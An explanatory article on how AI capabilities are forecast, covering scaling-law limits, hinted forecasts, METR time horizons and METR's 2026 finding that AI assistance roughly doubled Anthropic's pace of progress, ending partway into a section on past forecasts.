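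In one task, models learned addition from numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing almost completely. Larger models were more likely to succeed. The most common result therefore jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. On a related counting task, the graph of accuracy against size showed a sudden jump with one random seed and was almost a straight line with another.

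The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous error measure. They conclude that each model either has the skill or lacks it, and that scale changes the odds of having it. There was also a real threshold at three layers. No model with fewer layers learned to add the longer numbers, and successes appeared abruptly once models had three. But this threshold was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

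Training a small model many times could therefore give earlier warning. If each run has a 10% chance of producing a skill, a developer who trains one model will probably not see it. A developer who trains 20 has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once, which would show that models of that kind can acquire the skill. This is affordable with small models, but nobody is going to train a frontier model 20 times.

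It is less clear how much luck matters in practice. To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, reset its final layers to random values and retrained it on news mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10%, the models split into two groups, and above 20%, all scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing.

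A score near zero on a four-option test means that a model isn't producing valid answers. The ability to answer in the right format, rather than knowledge of law or chemistry, was therefore mainly what appeared suddenly. This can still matter to a forecaster, because a model that has the knowledge but can't follow the format looks the same on the test as one that lacks it.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

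Multiple-choice tests have a further difficulty, unrelated to jumps. Suppose a model gives a probability of 2% to the correct answer and 1% to the most likely wrong one. A larger model gives 4% to the correct answer and 5% to the same wrong one. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the correct answer, and its loss on that answer is lower, but it picks the wrong option.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) ran five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute. The correlation depended on how they scored the answers. On ARC Challenge, for example, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the probability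 of the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when they divided that probability by the total for all the available options, and it fell further when they scored answers only as right or wrong.

Training loss doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers, which a scaling law for loss gives no information about. Using the Brier score did not help, since it includes the wrong options too. This qualifies the 2023 paper, which has the same lead author, because it shows that a smoother score can remove a jump and still be hard to predict.

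These correlations are for single questions, and averaging over hundreds of questions should cancel out much of the noise. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks. But an average is less helpful to someone worried about one particular ability.

### How many tasks follow a trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, separately examined each of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' study. On 18 tasks, or 39%, scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores either got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. The tasks included popular benchmarks, so the researchers did not have to seek out unusual tasks to find these irregular results.

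The 39% figure, often cited as evidence that such forecasts are unreliable, is the share of tasks in one study, with one set of models, whose scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of loss. It is not a success rate for forecasts. A task that followed a regular S-curve would count as a failure. On the other hand, the lines were fitted to finished results, and a forecast made in advance would probably do worse.

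The experimental setup also affected the results. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, which used some of the same training text. On CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions, scores went up and down as loss fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some irregularity therefore comes from how the experiments were run, and better experiments might remove it.

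Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss could change which training data looked better. On one question-answering task, models trained on one collection of web text appeared to do better than models with the same loss trained on another. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed.

The apparent conflict between these results and the finding that models with equal loss perform equally well mostly disappears if the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments*, the 2026 study of small models by Lourie and colleagues, relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same training data and the same loss had the same abilities, even when they differed in size, settings, network design or how they split text into tokens. Du and colleagues had found the same for models of a single design.

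This is helpful for a developer comparing two designs on the same data, since the one with the lower loss should also be more capable. It is less helpful for forecasting, because under the correspondence two models with a loss of 1.9 will have the same abilities, but it doesn't show which abilities those will be if no one has yet trained a model that good. Developers also change their data between generations and add a great deal of post-training, after which the correspondence no longer applies.

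### Forecasting with partial solutions

Small models often score so close to zero on hard tests that their results are almost no help in predicting how larger ones will score. Many S-curves fit these near-zero scores but rise at quite different scales. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the test easier in measured steps.

The Stanford researchers give the model part of a worked solution and call the amount of help the hint level, *H*. At *H* = 0, the model takes the original test. They use three kinds of help. In truncation, the model sees the first part of the solution, so at *H* = 0.3 it sees the first 30%. In masking, it sees the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. At each token, it multiplies the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens by *H* and adds them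 to the scores of the model being tested.

One experiment used Delphi, a series of models trained on the same recipe with between 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The models attempted school mathematics word problems from GSM8K with varying amounts of the solution visible. Without hints, they barely scored until training compute reached 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly as the models saw more of the solution, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones.

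The small models now had scores that differed from one another, and the researchers could fit a formula for accuracy that combines compute and help:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β<sub>1</sub>C + β<sub>2</sub>H + β<sub>3</sub>))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-curve. A is the upper limit of accuracy, B is the bottom of the S-curve, and F is a floor for models too weak to make progress. β<sub>1</sub> measures the effect of more compute, β<sub>2</sub> measures the effect of more help, and β<sub>3</sub> sets where the rise begins.

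The formula assumes that help and compute are interchangeable at a fixed rate. If β<sub>2</sub> were four times β<sub>1</sub>, for example, raising the hint level by 0.5 would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 100. Hinted scores from small models lie on the rising part of the curve, so they show how quickly accuracy responds to compute and to help. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, the researchers entered its compute into the formula and set *H* to zero.

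The most impressive forecast spanned a thousandfold gap in compute. The researchers used logit mixing and fitted the formula to Delphi models trained with at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, then forecast the score of the model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast that was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

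Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested truncation and masking on Delphi and on four families of finished models from Alibaba and Google, using competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions from many fields. Averaging the two methods' forecasts gave a median error of 4.3 points across all families and benchmarks, compared with 21 for the ordinary method.

Part of that gap arises because the ordinary method can fail badly. When the researchers fitted it to the two smallest models in one family, it predicted a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

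Averaging two methods may also have hidden some of their weaknesses. On Delphi, forecasts from masking alone were substantially too low beyond a tenfold extrapolation, and those from truncation were substantially too high. The average was good because the errors largely cancelled, which might not happen for another family of models.

Random variation between training runs mattered here too. The logit-mixing forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points when the researchers used several seeds for most of the small models, and by 10.2 points when they used only the original seed at each level of compute.

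### The limits of hinting

The large Delphi model already existed when the researchers made their forecast, but they left its score out when fitting the formula. This is a fair test, but it's weaker than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which came before the result was known. Researchers who can check the answer may unintentionally choose a formula or a type of hint that happens to fit it.

The scale was also modest, since the largest training runs use at least a thousand times as much compute as the largest Delphi model. Today's best systems solve school word problems easily. Delphi was the only one of the five families trained as a controlled series, so there is little evidence about how the method works with other training recipes. The main comparisons also left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, the cases most like an ability that hasn't appeared yet.

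More fundamentally, truncation and masking need a worked solution to every problem. People can write these for school mathematics or for breaking into a known piece of software, but not for a scientific discovery that nobody has made. Logit mixing needs a stronger "teacher" model that splits text into tokens in the same way. For Delphi, the teacher was a small Llama model from Meta that could see the solution. When the researchers used teachers from within the finished model families, the forecasts were poor, partly because the teachers mentioned the "hint" in their answers.

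Van Adrichem and colleagues tested hinting only on questions that a model answers in a single turn, not on long tasks in which an AI agent uses tools over many steps. For long tasks, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model continue from there. They cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues that used this kind of hint to rank weak models. Forecasting a larger model's score may be harder than ranking weak ones, because agents can reach a goal by many routes, and a weak model might be unable to continue from a point it would never have reached by itself.

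The expense of testing is a strong reason to try forecasting abilities. A single attempt at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. In a separate experiment, giving weak models hints reduced the number of attempts needed to rank them. On competition mathematics, one attempt per problem with a hint ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without one.

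### Other methods from 2026

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also start from expert solutions, but they have the model read each solution instead of solving the problem itself. At every token, they record how well the model's predictions match what the expert wrote. A model that cannot finish a proof may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the earlier ones.

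They calculate 80 versions of this measure. Some give more weight to rare words, for example, and others to points where the model is uncertain. A weighted combination of these versions was used to predict how 18 models would rank on difficult reasoning tests. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement. For loss on general web text, the correlation was only 0.36. The models came from six families with different training data, so the poor result for loss is expected given the research on equal loss.

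Combining the measures matters, since the best single measure chosen in the same way reached only 0.54. To learn how to weight the measures, the researchers needed true scores for other tests and for some of the models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried ranking very weak models by their loss on worked solutions alone, and this did no better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam.

A ranking also differs from a hinted forecast because a developer can use it to predict which of two models will be better at olympiad programming, but not whether either will be any good at it. Patel and colleagues did forecast actual scores from early stages of training, with about half the error of existing methods. Their forecasts covered an 18-fold increase in compute, much less than the thousandfold gap in the Delphi forecast.

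Outsiders, who usually can't run experiments inside AI companies, can still compare the models those companies release. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each level of pre-training compute, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after post-training. The estimates followed an S-curve. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for example, the estimated score was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

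To test whether the curves stayed accurate over time, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, between 96% and 100% of the newer models fell below the old curve, close to the intended 98%. Nearly all models would also fall below a curve drawn much too high, but a second measure that penalises distance from the curve was stable too.

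Mathematics was the main exception. Newer models did better than the old curve allowed with the same pre-training compute, which suggests that better training methods were raising the limit. A better method could also shift the curves for the other benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues say that those curves would then need to be refitted. They also checked each curve only within the range of compute it already covered. Their results therefore show that a curve can remain valid for a few months, but not that it can predict what a much larger model will do.

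Hinting, proxy metrics and public test results all require a test for the ability in question, so a safety team can apply them only to dangers it has already thought of and written a test for. Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that developers don't explicitly train language models for many of the tasks the models can perform, and that nobody is likely to know the full range of those tasks. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, there are no small-model scores to extrapolate, whether the ability grows smoothly or suddenly.

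## Trends over time and the speed-up of 2026

Scaling laws don't predict when something will happen, so forecasters usually plot how good each new model is against its release date and extend the line. This worked fairly well for several years. But in November 2026, METR estimated that for the past year Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up now came from AI's help with the research.

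### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark shows progress for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it relies on item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a simple form, it assumes that:

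score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the S-curve function used in the hinted forecasts. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the available scores at once.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.15. A model with a capability of 140 scores 18%, one at 150 scores 50%, and one at 170 scores 95%. The benchmark can barely distinguish between models above 170, but a model at 170 would score only 50% on a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of their tests overlap to place them on the same scale.

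The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores mean anything. In the example, every ten points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 4.5, so a straight line on the index doesn't mean models gain the same amount of skill each year. The index also depends on what its benchmarks contain. If developers improve their models more on benchmark-like tasks than on other work, the index will overstate progress.

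### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the three sets of tasks in METR's original tests. One had 66 single steps of software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and another had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and records which tasks a model completes. It then fits an S-curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

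For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, METR first reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures determine the curve of success rate against task length, which implies about 96% success on one-minute tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. Because the curve is so flat, small changes in success rate change the horizon a lot. If success on eight-hour tasks rose by seven points to 50%, and the curve kept its slope, the 50% horizon would grow by two-thirds.

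The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that METR put into its tasks, but he considers the whole approach flawed. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he objects to using human time to measure difficulty. One of METR's tasks, writing code that matches payments across currencies and time zones, takes experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. It may be hard for a model because it has many edge cases, or it may be long but routine, and the human time alone doesn't show which. The horizon is therefore more useful for comparing models on software tasks than for judging which jobs they can do.

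| Model | Released | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | – | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | – | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
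| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3 come from METR's older task set. Most of the later ones come from a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026. Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher on the revised set than on the older one.

### What a straight line combines

A trend in AI capabilities over time combines the effects of compute, algorithms, training methods and, recently, AI's own help with the research. The trend can stay steady while the contributions of these factors change, and it can speed up or slow down even if compute keeps growing at the same rate.

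Researchers have tried to separate the two largest contributions, training compute and algorithms. The 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Combined with the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute, this gives a 14-fold annual increase in effective compute, meaning the compute a developer using the old methods would have needed for the same performance. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about three-fifths of that growth and algorithms for two-fifths. The split is rough because the two growth rates come from different periods and the algorithmic one covers only pre-training.

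AI assistance contributes mostly by helping researchers find better algorithms sooner, so such a split counts its effect under "algorithms" rather than separately. Measuring its share would require knowing how quickly the researchers would have found the same improvements without it.

The trend had already steepened once. Epoch AI compared seven ways to describe the index's rise over time, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with one break, and an exponential curve. The choice affects the forecast, because a line with a break continues at its new rate while an exponential keeps getting steeper. Epoch concluded that frontier models' rate of improvement nearly doubled in 2024, a finding Matheus Popst quotes in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons also grew faster, at about tenfold a year, up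 from threefold before 2024.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the usual explanation for the acceleration in 2024. Popst argues that the acceleration may have been temporary because developers started out using very little compute for this training. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by enlarging its total budget by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, another tenfold increase requires a total budget 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

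### One starting point, three forecasts

METR's January 2026 figures gave three doubling times for the time horizon. It was 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. All three came from the same set of measurements with different starting dates. For Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, they lead to very different forecasts for a model released a year later:

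| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 | about 19 hours |
| 131 days | 2.8 | about 37 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | about 92 hours |

These are roughly half a week, one week and more than two weeks of human work, at 40 hours a week. The data couldn't show whether 2024 was a temporary deviation, as anyone using the longest record would have assumed, or the new normal, as anyone using the shortest would have.

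METR's tests could not have settled it afterwards either. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, few of which were that long. To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails, and the best models were by then completing most of its tasks. For Opus 4.5, the statistical upper limit on the horizon was already more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data.

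The flat curve makes the horizon more sensitive to individual results. With the slope implied by Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, a model that solves five out of ten eight-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of eight hours, while one that solves four has a horizon of about four hours. A single failure matters less in practice because METR uses many tasks to estimate the curve, but long tasks still have a large influence on the longest horizons. Statistical choices also affect the estimates. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes in February and later revised it to about 12 hours, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

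Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and time because a skilled person can take days on each attempt. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most evidence about how fast models are improving comes from models that companies have released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, also draws on material that Anthropic had not released. METR worked with the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

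The commentator Zvi quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its pre-training and reinforcement learning had become, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

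METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to hugobowne, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Anthropic links these scores to Epoch's public data, but the two overlap little, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

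METR put this ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, Anthropic would have needed roughly two years to make the progress it made in one. METR's overall judgement was also that the pace of progress had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only uncertainty in the fitted lines, because it also allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress.

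Zvi notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic had three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With public models alone, Zvi says, one could still see a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, and otherwise no change of pace.

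Training compute was still growing and contributing to progress, but METR was confident that its growth had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration. METR attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. AI contributed mainly by assisting researchers, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

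Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier, when using Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and METR found them difficult to interpret.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, data, or compute for training and experiments. But it was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

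### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material. METR said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

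Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

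METR published the growth ratio and its confidence interval, which outsiders can partly check against public models. But they have to take METR's word that AI caused most of the acceleration, because the reasons are redacted. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. Its staff disagreed about parts of the assessment. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it might have welcomed a report of rapid progress, though it had less obvious reason to welcome one of rising danger.

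### How much faster researchers would have to work

AI assistance has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She is employed by METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra's calculation begins with effective compute, which grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. For the growth rate of effective compute to double, the rate of algorithmic progress has to triple if algorithms accounted for half of the original growth, or rise 2.5-fold if they accounted for two-thirds. She allows for a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

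Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which research output is proportional to the square root of labour times experiment compute. If experiment compute doesn't grow any faster, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this. AI's contribution has to keep increasing to maintain a doubled rate of improvement, and Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that researchers would now have to be working about ten times as fast.

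That is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because Cotra's result is very sensitive to its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experiment compute in her model, the four- to ninefold range would fall to between 2.8-fold and 5.2-fold.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR concluded from this that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that each line was as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His result is a minimum for an earlier period, so it is compatible with Cotra's tenfold estimate but gives it little support.

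### Other explanations for the doubling

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, describes two possible problems that METR itself raised. The acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and not to messier work. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look higher.

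The speed-up may also have been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic calculated that its models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, but the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. The LessWrong commenter dprkay, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), replotted METR's chart and found that the data ruled out a jump alone but fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If the jump came from Mythos being a larger model, it would be a gain from scale, and AI assistance would account for less of the speed-up.

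*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts by a pseudonymous writer, offers a more serious challenge. He looked at each company's best models separately and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. So two companies each had one doubling, about a year apart, rather than the industry's rate doubling twice to four times the original. He asks why the second doubling shouldn't have the same cause as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic might have adopted later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024 to have caused it.

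Benjamin Todd describes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* how the combined revenue of several companies can speed up even if none of them is growing faster. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total could speed up just because Anthropic made up more of it. An index of the best model available has a similar weakness, because its slope can change when one company overtakes another.

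This doesn't rule out AI assistance at Anthropic. METR had looked at the company's reinforcement learning records, and it allowed for other causes in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have sustained it. A steady rate since then is also compatible with both explanations, because on Cotra's account AI has to contribute more and more just to keep the rate constant. The evidence that might distinguish them is probably in the redacted part.

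Another possible explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that this appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can also spend more on staff, data or experiments.

### OpenAI's smaller increase

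If coding agents can double a company's rate of progress, OpenAI should have benefited as well. On 18 November, it published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which reports how its researchers use agents and how well the agents perform. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the news site iXBT. Epoch's estimate for the industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, and the different tests and dates could easily account for that.

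OpenAI's researchers had meanwhile increased their use of agents. The same article reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices, and the top tenth used about $23,000 or more. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

The agents also became more successful. From March to October, the share of tasks they completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they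 moved on to harder ones, the success rates understate the improvement.

When OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would do as well as a full team without agents, having agents is equivalent to having about 1.7 times the staff. Neither this figure nor the 12-fold gain at Anthropic is a measurement of output. Still, the gap between them is so large that researchers at one or both companies are probably misjudging the benefit, unless Anthropic's internal models are far more useful than OpenAI's. OpenAI had also cautioned in its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures such as the amount of code written, because research has many other bottlenecks.

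Naam sees a much larger gap between benchmarks and real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolating from capability indexes gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster.

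Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. In March, its agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks. The length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are attempting longer work but remain unreliable on short tasks. A company that wants to replace its researchers would need agents that are reliable.

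OpenAI's figures make it hard to believe that coding agents double the pace of progress wherever companies use them heavily, which is the strongest reading of METR's report. The figures fit well with nostalgebraist's account, in which OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and Anthropic caught up later. But they don't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because the companies have different models, staff and research methods. The doubling at Anthropic seems fairly well established, at least for benchmark-like tasks. AI assistance probably contributed, but it's unclear how much.

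### How progress can change its own rate

Suppose someone in October 2025 had forecast Anthropic's progress by extending the trend in its index. On dprkay's reading, METR's new trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one rose by about 15. A year later, the forecast would have been about 14 points too low. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If this roughly holds for Anthropic's index too, the forecast would have underestimated task length by a factor of about seven.

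The speed-up is consistent with the scaling laws. Loss could still have followed compute as expected, because Anthropic seems to have found ways to get more capability from the same growth in compute. But this weakens the claim that AI is predictable from scale. Suppose compute originally supplied 60% of the growth in effective compute. If total growth then doubled while compute grew at its old rate, compute would now supply only 30%. The rest depends on how quickly people and AI systems find better methods, and nobody has a formula for that comparable to a scaling law.

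AI assistance differs from the other causes of progress because a more capable model can help to build its successor, whereas more compute makes further compute easier to buy only through the money it earns. Better models speed up research, but each further improvement is harder to find. If the speed-up outweighs the added difficulty, progress keeps accelerating until it meets some other limit. Otherwise, it settles back towards the pace that compute and staff allow.

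Forecasts depend heavily on which effect is stronger. Anthropic's index would rise by 29 points in the next year if its current rate held, but the increase might fall back to about 15 if the acceleration came from a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning. If every further 29 points doubled the rate again, the index would become infinite in about 17 months. That is impossible, so a bottleneck would have to slow the growth first, but the calculation doesn't show when. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation, based on this kind of compounding, implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year, but she doesn't present this as an established result.

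The change in rate is also hard to recognise while it is happening. Anthropic's trend steepened around October 2025. A year later, even with access to the company's records, METR could say only that the rate had probably risen by between 30% and 200%.

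## How past forecasts turned out

After a change of pace, many people feel that they had expected it, but only forecasts they recorded beforehand, with a number and a date, can show whether they did. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts from AI researchers and from superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on earlier questions. Most of the forecasts were far too low on test scores in 2022, while a large survey was fairly close in 2025. Most forecasters who gave numbers for 2026 expected much less AI-driven acceleration than METR reported that November.

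### The jump in mathematics in 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems from Steinhardt's group, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects.

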